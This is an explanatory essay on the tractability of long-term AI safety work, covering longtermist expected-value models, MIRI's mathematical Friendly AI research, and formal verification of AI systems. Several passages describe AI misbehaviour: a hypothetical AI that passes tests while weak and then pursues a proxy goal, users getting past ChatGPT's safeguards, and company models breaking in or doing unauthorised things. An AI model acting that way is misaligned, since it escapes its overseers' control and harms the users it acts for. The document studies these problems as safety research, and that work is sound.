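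Tarsney also distinguishes being unable to change the far future from not knowing how. Someone who knew the chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. He concludes that if people today can't improve the far future, the reason is probably ignorance rather than lack of power. This distinction matters for tractability because research can reduce ignorance.

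His model compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life by saving roughly 333 people. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. To estimate that increase, he assumes that all of humanity could raise the chance by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for a thousand years. The money buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this assumption far too pessimistic, and chooses it to make the test hard.

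The benefit then lasts until a *nullifying event*, after which it no longer matters whether civilisation survived those first thousand years. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that people had saved. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve and take its place. If such events occur at a constant yearly rate *k*, the chance that the benefit survives for *t* years is e^(−*kt*). Meanwhile, if humanity settles the stars at a steady speed in all directions, the number of settled stars grows with *t*³. Leaving out constants, the total benefit is:

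∫ *t*³ e^(−*kt*) d*t* = 6/*k*⁴

The fourth power makes the value of the research very sensitive to *k*, the rate of nullifying events. Halving *k* makes the research 16 times as valuable, and a tenfold change in *k* changes its value about ten-thousandfold. According to a note in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the research does more good than the public health programmes only if the rate is below about 0.000135 per year. At that rate, the benefit has an even chance of lasting about 5,100 years.

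The break-even point also depends on expansion into space. If ten billion people stayed on Earth instead, the same calculation puts it at about one nullifying event every 50 million years, and hardly anyone could claim to know that human affairs are that stable.

Uncertainty about the rate of nullifying events strengthens the case for the research, as it did in Thorstad's model. Suppose someone is 99% sure that these events are ten times more common than the break-even rate, and gives a 1% chance that they are ten times rarer. The first possibility makes the research worth about a ten-thousandth as much as the public health programmes, and the second about 10,000 times as much. On average it is worth about 100 times as much, almost entirely because of the possibility given a 1% chance. Tarsney concludes that the case for the far future looks strong for people who maximise expected value and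 accept tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, but that on some plausible views about the world it depends on those probabilities.

### Larger stakes and longer success

In both models, counting more of the future raises the stakes but also requires the benefit to last longer. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over many. Suppose ten billion people live in each century. The table shows how low the risk must be in each century for humanity to have an even chance of surviving the whole period.

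| Period counted | Lives at stake | Highest risk per century for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10^10 | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 10^12 | 0.7% |
| 1 million years | 10^14 | 0.007% |
| 1 billion years | 10^17 | 0.000007% |

The last row has ten million times as many lives at stake as the first, and the risk per century has to be about seven million times lower. Someone who says a project could secure 10^17 lives is therefore also making a claim about how safe humanity will be for a billion years after the project ends.

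Larger stakes do lower the chance of success if success includes humanity surviving for longer. Suppose engineers have a 60% chance of deflecting an asteroid that would otherwise kill everyone, and all other dangers together carry a 1% risk of extinction per century. The chance that they deflect it and humanity then survives 10,000 years is about 22%. For 100,000 years it is about 0.003%. The chance of deflecting the asteroid is 60% in both cases, but the second requires humanity to survive the other dangers for ten times as long.

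This doubt about later centuries should count only once, like any doubt in Karnofsky's adjustment. A critic who has already lowered the expected number of future people because humanity may die out later should not lower the 60% for the same reason.

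## How far did the attempt to solve Friendly AI by mathematics get?

Jonah Sinick doubted MIRI's approach in 2010, three years before Muehlhauser asked him for objections. He said that nobody seemed to know how to start on Friendly AI, though he didn't claim it was impossible. MIRI's programme is a good test of such doubts because its staff chose the problem largely for its stakes, worked on it for about twenty years and then published their own assessment of the work.

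In a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser gave a short version, suggested by Nick Beckstead, of the case for this research. Its premises are that the far future matters most, that machine intelligence will affect the far future more than anything else will, and that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out well. Muehlhauser called the last premise the most dubious and the least explored. That premise is about tractability, and the other two don't support it, however large the stakes are.

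### Why Yudkowsky wanted a theory

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student in computer science (MIRI 2014). In the transcript MIRI published, Yudkowsky explains why he didn't think ordinary testing could make an AI more capable than humans safe.

Such an AI would probably rewrite its own code, and a mistake in a rewrite could permanently change its goals. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of changing them, the original goals would survive 500 rewrites less than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky expected the AI to reason about the outside world with probabilities, but he wanted the part that approves rewrites to be as reliable as a valid proof. He worried more about goals than about beliefs because experience corrects beliefs. An AI that expects objects to fall upwards will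 soon see them fall down, but if a tenth of its goals change, nothing it observes will show that the change was a mistake.

Yudkowsky also doubted that tests on a weak AI could predict what a powerful one would do. After seeing 1,000 good items drawn from a well-mixed barrel, he would trust the next one, which by Laplace's rule has a 1 in 1,002 chance of being bad. But an AI that has just become far more capable isn't another item from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that aims to make people smile. It passes every test while it can do that only by making them happy, but once it can manufacture smiling faces, it no longer needs to make anyone happy.

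Steinhardt and Amodei found this example strange. An AI needs a detailed model of people to act in the real world, and they thought one with such a crude goal would probably fail much earlier. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers wouldn't know which of the two it was pursuing. His answer is a strong reason to find out what an AI's goals are, but a weaker reason to think that only a mathematical theory can reveal them. Steinhardt preferred to look for better statistical guarantees.

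Muehlhauser also feared that influential people would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, which might leave too little time to develop the mathematics.

### Problems and tasks

In *Friendly AI Research and Taskification* (2010), Sinick borrowed a distinction between problems and tasks. Making a peanut butter sandwich is a task for someone who has the ingredients and knows the steps, but a problem for someone who has no bread. *Taskification* means dividing a problem into pieces on which people can make systematic progress. Sinick argued that nobody can solve a problem without doing this, and he couldn't find anyone who had done it for Friendly AI. He could imagine routes to a general AI, but until someone knew how that AI would work inside, he couldn't see how to write code that would make it recognise humans as special, let alone care about them. He thought it more promising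 to copy the brain of a trusted, intelligent person into a computer.

The replies included several attempts at a list of tasks:

- Yudkowsky's first item was a decision theory for an agent that can modify the very part of itself that makes modifications. Sinick replied that this was a question about AI in general, and that a research programme is only as strong as its weakest link.
- Another commenter proposed working out what information defines a decision problem, then how to extract that information from a person, and then how to build an AI that solves the person's problem. Sinick thought the later steps were still too vague to judge.
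- A researcher visiting MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, said that he and his colleagues had lists of hundreds of subproblems. He admitted that they didn't know which ones needed solving.

Someone else pointed out that nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb in 1939, yet two had been dropped on cities by 1945. Sinick looked up the history, found that Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr had all doubted that atomic energy would soon be practical, and decided to give less weight to expert pessimism. Another commenter replied that nobody knew how to teleport in 1939 either. A third noted that if only importance determined the value of the work, praying to Zeus would look even better than Friendly AI research, so the chance of success must count too.

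The comparison with 1939 supports Sinick's case more than he acknowledged. Fermi had uranium, so he could propose a measurement that would show whether a chain reaction was possible, whereas researchers on Friendly AI had no AI of the relevant kind to experiment on.

Karnofsky made a similar point in the 2013 conversation. He agreed that someone would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought this would be easier in a laboratory, where people could experiment on a real AI. Yudkowsky distrusted anyone who hoped to succeed without understanding the basic problem. He compared them to people building a theorem-proving program without knowing what an ideal one would do with unlimited computing power. He said that if someone described exactly how humans would supervise an AI, he could point out how the AI would kill them. The proposal to let humans supervise an AI also wasn't yet a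 task by Sinick's standard.

### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI gave Sinick a better answer by producing problems a mathematician could work on. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

Suppose the computer on the asteroid mission may carry out a manoeuvre only after proving that it is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Engineers offer to replace its program with a faster one that follows the same rule. The old program can't check each future manoeuvre in advance, since the point of the new program is to find manoeuvres that the old one can't. It therefore needs a general argument:

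1. The new program will carry out a manoeuvre only if *T* proves that the manoeuvre is safe.
2. If *T* proves that a manoeuvre is safe, it is safe.
3. So every manoeuvre the new program carries out will be safe.

Step 2 sounds harmless, but the old program has to prove it in *T*. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that:

if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

So *T* can prove "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements it proves anyway. If *T* proved step 2 for every manoeuvre, it would also prove that every manoeuvre is safe, including one that steers the asteroid into the city. If *T* is reliable, the old program can't complete the argument and must reject the new program, even though both follow the same rule. It also can't prove in general that whatever it proves in the future will be true.

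The short proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". It assumes that *T* proves □φ → φ.

- If *T* proves ψ, then *T* proves □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ means. *T* also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is ordinary arithmetic. Together these give a proof of φ. This reasoning can itself take place inside *T*, so *T* proves □ψ → □φ.
- Combining this with the assumption, *T* proves □ψ → φ.
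- But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ. It follows that *T* proves □ψ, and therefore φ.

Researchers found several ways around part of the obstacle. The simplest uses a hierarchy of systems, each of which adds the axiom that everything the system below it proves is true. A program on level 100 can then trust a successor on level 99, but the programs run out of levels after 100 replacements. Using infinitely many levels doesn't help, because any descent through such a hierarchy still ends after finitely many steps.

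Another method replaces the number of levels with an unspecified number κ. Each program shows that its plans are safe for κ more steps, and its successor needs to show this for only κ − 1 steps. All the programs can then use the same system, but none of them can determine how long the guarantee lasts.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing proof with probability. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin of error, though not exactly. They proved that such an assignment exists, but no computer could calculate it.

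Löb's theorem rules out one design for safe self-improvement, in which an agent acts only on proofs and demands a proof that its successor's proofs are reliable. It leaves open whether other designs could work. MIRI studied this design as a simple model of the broader question of how a reasoner can justifiably trust one smarter than itself. Neural networks don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so removing the obstacle is neither necessary nor sufficient to make them safe.

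### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known mathematical result concerns uncertainty about logical facts. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π might sensibly give it a 10% chance of being 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of π, so the probability that it is 7 must be 0 or 1. A real reasoner, including an AI that must judge a program it has no time to analyse, needs probabilities in between.

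In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 10 cents means a 10% probability. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs, and the prices meet the paper's standard if none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

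Suppose shares in "this digit is 7" always cost 10 cents, but a fast program can pick out a group of digits of which a fifth are 7s. The program could buy 1,000 shares in those digits for $100, receive about $200 and repeat this for ever. Prices that meet the standard must therefore eventually rise to about 20 cents for those digits. If no fast program can find a pattern, 10 cents is the right price.

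Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices, and that over time the prices settle down and obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list an endless series of provable statements, their prices approach $1 as the list grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find. The prices also come to reflect trust in the algorithm's own later prices, and this trust is roughly justified. Löb's theorem forbids something close to this for proofs, but uncertainty makes it possible here.

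The paper left large gaps. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, and don't limit how many bad prices come first. The paper also deals only with beliefs, not with how an agent should choose its actions, and an agent with good beliefs could still have terrible goals.

Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, considered this serious progress on two or perhaps three of the big problems on MIRI's agenda. In a comment collected in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, he also acknowledged one of the main criticisms from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that Karnofsky helped found. The funder doubted that *agent foundations*, MIRI's name for this theory of ideal reasoners, would be useful for AI alignment. Both judgements could be right. By 2016 MIRI had met part of Sinick's objection, since it had well-defined tasks and was completing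 some of them. But it still had no list of tasks that would add up to a Friendly AI when completed.

### MIRI's change of strategy

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research that involved more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. At the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed". He wasn't referring to agent foundations, but in 2022 a colleague reported that he and Yudkowsky regarded their past alignment research in general as a failure. The colleague said the work was producing results, but too slowly to matter before someone built a dangerous AI.

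In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. In a poll the previous autumn, MIRI's researchers had given a median estimate of nine years until general AI. In a footnote to the announcement, one staff member disagreed with the change, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

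MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of AI that is much smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book on the danger in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on how governments could enforce a halt. MIRI still funds a small amount of technical alignment work.

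Yudkowsky and Soares haven't concluded that alignment is impossible. They think humanity should first make people smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people. Sinick recommended something similar in 2010.

Some researchers are more hopeful about the mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, argues that "the goals of a given agent" is a natural idea that probably has a short mathematical definition. An AI could then work out the goals people had before anyone switched it on, and it would gain nothing by deceiving or killing them, because that wouldn't change those earlier goals. She considers the problem tricky but probably tractable. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to predict people's preferences about situations unlike any in its data, and that nothing it could observe would show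 whether it was right. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of what trained neural networks do. Its work doesn't depend on anyone building an AI from the ground up to suit a theory.

### Insoluble, wrong method or too little time?

The record gives little reason to think the problem is insoluble. Nobody has proved that Friendly AI is impossible, and researchers got around parts of the obstacles they studied. The effort was also small. One commenter on Sinick's 2010 post guessed that the world spent $1–2 million a year on Friendly AI.

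The earlier model of a problem of unknown difficulty gives a rough estimate of how much this failure lowers the chance of success. It assumed a 70% chance that a problem can be solved with somewhere between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years of work. If MIRI's programme took about 100 researcher-years, which is only a guess, its failure lowers that chance to about 65%. Increasing the total to 1,000 researcher-years would then have about a 16% chance of solving the problem. These numbers are illustrative, but even a much more pessimistic starting estimate would hardly change, because so little work has been done.

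Time was a much more serious difficulty. In 2013 Yudkowsky said he thought there were very few things people couldn't do in 200 years. By 2024 most of his colleagues expected to have about ten years. MIRI itself seems to think the problem is soluble but unlikely to be solved in time.

The method also didn't suit the AI that companies built. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably a jumble of machine learning and narrower programs. Yudkowsky thought nobody could add Friendliness to such a system afterwards, so MIRI worked on theory for a different kind of system. The work could help only if the people who built the first powerful AI chose that kind, and MIRI had little influence over them, so more time alone might not have been enough. But the mismatch doesn't show that mathematics is useless for alignment, and Christiano has tried to avoid this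 mismatch in his later research.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a longstanding critic of MIRI's plan, argues that having a small team build a Friendly AI was a bad plan even if alignment turned out to be easy, because the team could never have been sure that it had found every hidden danger. A careful team would never have switched the AI on, which would have made its work pointless, and switching it on anyway would have been reckless. He adds that the plan encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

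Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that showing a plan to be bad isn't enough when the alternatives may be worse. He thought that a large government project would have most of the same faults, and that someone was going to build powerful AI in any case. Others doubted that MIRI ever firmly planned to build such an AI itself, and the evidence is mixed. Yudkowsky usually spoke as if MIRI or something like it would, while Muehlhauser hoped this wouldn't be necessary. In early 2013 they compromised on a mission statement that allowed it only "as necessary". Dai's argument is strong against a secret project by a few people but weaker against publishing theorems, which anyone can check and use.

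### Experiments on real models

In August 2026, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems, mitigated ten chosen failures. This is the kind of progress Sinick couldn't find in 2010, because mitigating each failure was a task that someone could define, attempt and check. The result also supports Karnofsky's view that better AI would provide better tools for alignment research.

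Ten successes on ten chosen failures don't give a success rate for alignment problems in general. People can choose only failures they already know about, and mitigating a failure may only make it rarer. Yudkowsky was most concerned about failures that first appear when an AI becomes much more capable, and nobody could have put those on the list.

Yudkowsky was wrong, however, about how much effort there would be. In 2013 Steinhardt predicted that companies would have strong incentives to get an AI's goals right well before it surpassed people. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in thirty years. Thirteen years later, the largest AI companies have whole teams working on alignment, although Yudkowsky might say that they have avoided the hardest part.

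Their methods aren't yet reliable, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed. But if a company delays a new model's release after finding in its own tests that the model sometimes does things its users haven't authorised, the tests have worked in the sense that they exposed the fault before the public had the model.

Such a failure would be easier to work on than the one Yudkowsky feared, because the company could change the model and test it again. If a revised version stayed within its limits in 1,000 independent tests and then did similar work under similar conditions, Laplace's rule would again give about a 1 in 1,000 chance of it overstepping them on the next task. That figure would no longer apply if the company gave the model much more power than it had in the tests.

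## Can formal proof show that an AI system is safe?

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written specification, usually with a computer checking each step. A system that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next task, but a proof can cover every case at once by reasoning about the system's rules. For example, a program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

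The specification can still leave out something people want. Suppose the specification for a list-sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for an AI that gives medical advice.

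### The seL4 kernel

One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, a small *kernel*. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls which other programs may use the computer's memory and devices. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 in assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with a proof of 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design and much new research.

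The seL4 proof shows that the C code does exactly what its specification describes. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the translated code matches the C, so engineers no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the hardware and set the system up correctly. For example, the proof doesn't protect two programs that are meant to be isolated if engineers let them write to each other's memory.

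The developers of the seL4 kernel report that nobody has found a departure from the specification in its verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is their own count, but outside researchers found something similar when they tested compilers. After six years of processor time, the researchers had found wrong translations by every compiler they tested except CompCert, which has a proof of correctness.

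Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the seL4 kernel and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Proving the kernel correct is equally hard whether it runs a toy or a helicopter, because the code is the same. Higher stakes do make it more important to check the proof's assumptions.

Size makes verification hard. At seL4's rate of 300 lines per person-year, a program of a million lines would take about 3,300 person-years to verify. Ammann says the effort has scaled poorly with size, which suggests that even this estimate is too low.

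### Guaranteed Safe AI

The specification of seL4 covers only what happens inside a computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world, including systems more intelligent than people. Their approach has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI took a given action.
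- The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* is a program that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. If it can't, it may still prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing too weak for dangerous systems. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

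Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI. They say that even an AI nobody understands could be required to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. This is more practical than it sounds because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. For example, it takes some searching to find that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but only one multiplication to check it.

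If a guarantee means a proof, Tegmark and Omohundro's claim is nearly true by definition. But an AI without a proof won't necessarily do harm, and they distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one where people can be highly confident of safety. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that the law should ban general AI unless its makers can at least quantify its safety, as drug makers must.

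### How each part can fail

Omohundro believes that makers of self-driving cars will need to provide safety certificates that a computer can check. Suppose an AI drives a car at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, and brakes as soon as its camera shows a person ahead. The world model assumes that the brakes reduce the speed by 7 metres per second every second. Ignoring the reaction time, the stopping distance is:

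speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 14² ÷ (2 × 7) = 14 metres

The specification requires that the car never hit a pedestrian who was at least 14 metres away when the car could first see them. A proof of this could fail to protect people in several ways:

- **World model:** On ice, the braking rate might be only 1 metre per second every second, so the car needs 98 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but the car hits the pedestrian.
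- **Specification:** The specification mentions only pedestrians, so a car that drives into a cyclist still meets it.
- **Verifier:** The proof requires the AI to recognise every pedestrian from the camera's images. The verifier may run out of time before proving this, or may accept a false proof because of a bug.

If the verifier runs out of time, the engineers at least know that they have no proof. A wrong world model or specification is more dangerous, because the engineers then have a valid proof and may not check any further.

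The engineers could make the world model more cautious by allowing for every braking rate from 1 to 7. The car would then have to stay below about 19 km/h, even in summer, to be able to stop within 14 metres on ice, unless it could tell when the road was icy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach to human behaviour, in which the world model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks every possibility. But if pedestrians might step into the road at any moment, the car can hardly drive past a pavement, and the easiest car to verify is one that doesn't drive at all.

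### Incomplete models and undefined harm

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says one kind of proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

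An incomplete model can still be useful. The engineers in the car example, for instance, need only a lower limit on the braking rate. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the system stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. When ε is 1 in 100,000, that is about 90% over 10,000 steps but only 0.005% over a million. The true probability of staying safe for a million steps may be much higher, but a guarantee of 0.005% is almost useless. Nobody knows how to show that ε is small for a model of an economy or a crowd.

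They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger to humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI could carry out a harmful plan using a model that covers only what the plan involves, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every way the AI could cause harm. Humans might also be unable to check the AI's own model. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them more likely to be true.

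Harm is hard to define as well as to predict. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties, and expect specifications to be easier to write for narrow tasks, such as limiting how toxic a newly designed medicine may be.

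In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He expects people to face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI to become much better at mathematics. That improvement would make proofs easier to find, but it wouldn't supply missing facts about biology.

### How large a network can people verify?

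Neural networks are hard to verify because their units interact in many combinations. A common type of unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose two such units receive *x* and −*x*, where *x* is between −1 and 1, and the network adds their outputs. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the two ranges puts the sum between 0 and 2. But the sum never exceeds 1, because at least one unit outputs zero for any *x*.

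To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, a verifier can consider positive and negative values of *x* separately and find a maximum of 1 in each case. With 300 units there can be up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Good verifiers rule out large groups of cases at once, but they can still run out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that verification tools now compete on. One long-running set contains 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and only five inputs. When researchers first verified these networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed just under two minutes for each check.

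The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training, though its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool could verify it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. Language models use a design called a transformer, which is especially hard to verify. The competition's main set of transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

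The competition mostly tests modest properties, such as whether tiny changes to a picture can change how a network classifies it. Kaulen ran 60,000 of these checks on networks trained to make such proofs possible, and 2,994 checks did not finish within 1,000 seconds. One network classified about 84% of its test pictures correctly, but he could prove for only 66% that it would still be right after tiny changes. A successful check covers only pictures very close to the one tested. It doesn't show that the network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

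Another set of problems involves recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network, not the language model, just as seL4's proof leaves out the hardware. The language model might therefore turn an unusual wording of the question into numbers that the proof doesn't cover.

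Tegmark suggests getting around the size of neural networks by extracting the algorithms they have learned. In *Provably Safe AI* he describes a network that had learned to add. An automated method turned its algorithm into ordinary code, which his team proved adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. But addition has an exact specification and a short algorithm, and much of what a language model does may have neither.

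### Is proof impossible in principle?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that even if someone built a safe AI, proving it safe would be impossible. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is possible, but past revisions have hardly changed what physics predicts about cars and bridges.

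Yampolskiy and others also appeal to *Rice's theorem*, a 1953 result about what programs can find out about other programs. It states that no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The argument works like this for safety:

1. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program will ever launch a missile.
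2. Take any program *P* that can't launch a missile itself. Write a new program that runs *P* and launches a missile if *P* ever finishes.
3. The new program is dangerous exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such *P* will finish.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every *P*, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about *every* program, but it is still possible to prove that particular programs are safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never launch a missile. The proof of seL4 is a much larger example. Engineers can design programs to be easy to prove safe and refuse to run any program that comes without a proof. They will reject some safe programs this way, but they won't run a dangerous one if the specification and assumptions are right.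 The Löbian obstacle that MIRI studied also rules out one ambitious goal and leaves narrower ones open.

Rice's theorem matters more for an AI that writes and runs its own programs. No checker can judge all of them correctly, so the AI would have to limit itself to programs that it can prove safe. Its usefulness would then depend on how many useful programs have proofs that it can find. The theorem doesn't prevent verifying a single calculation by an ordinary neural network, because that calculation always finishes, but the number of cases makes verification difficult.

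### Cheaper proofs

AI may greatly reduce the work of verification, since models can already write some proofs in a form that a computer can check. AI can also help write verification tools. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool placed second out of 13 in the 2026 competition was built by its makers in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, so the tool's high place is good evidence that it works, though not a proof.

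Progress in AI has already changed the largest British project in the field. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been running its Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024, with £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its first director, David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

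In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, wrote in May 2026 that international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

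The new aim is easier because, as with seL4, a firewall's specification mostly concerns software. A verified firewall could help keep a hostile AI out of a power station, but it wouldn't show that any AI is safe. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise supports verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety.

Faster proofs don't make specifications more complete. If AI made verification a thousand times faster, the 25 person-years of work on seL4 would shrink to about nine days. But if one specification in ten omits something important, engineers who verify 10,000 programs instead of ten will have about 1,000 flawed specifications instead of one. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

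Companies that sell verified code face the same problem. In a press release, the start-up Lanyon AI (2026) claims that code from its AI is guaranteed to match its formal specification. Even if this is true, the specification may not match what the customer wanted. Dalrymple argues that an AI will find it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the program that always returns an empty list would still pass, because it meets the incomplete specification.

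Making proofs easier to produce could still help people find such gaps. An engineer could ask an AI to prove that the car's specification also protects cyclists, and the AI might respond with an example in which the car meets the specification but hits a cyclist. The engineer could then correct the specification, but someone must first think to ask about cyclists.
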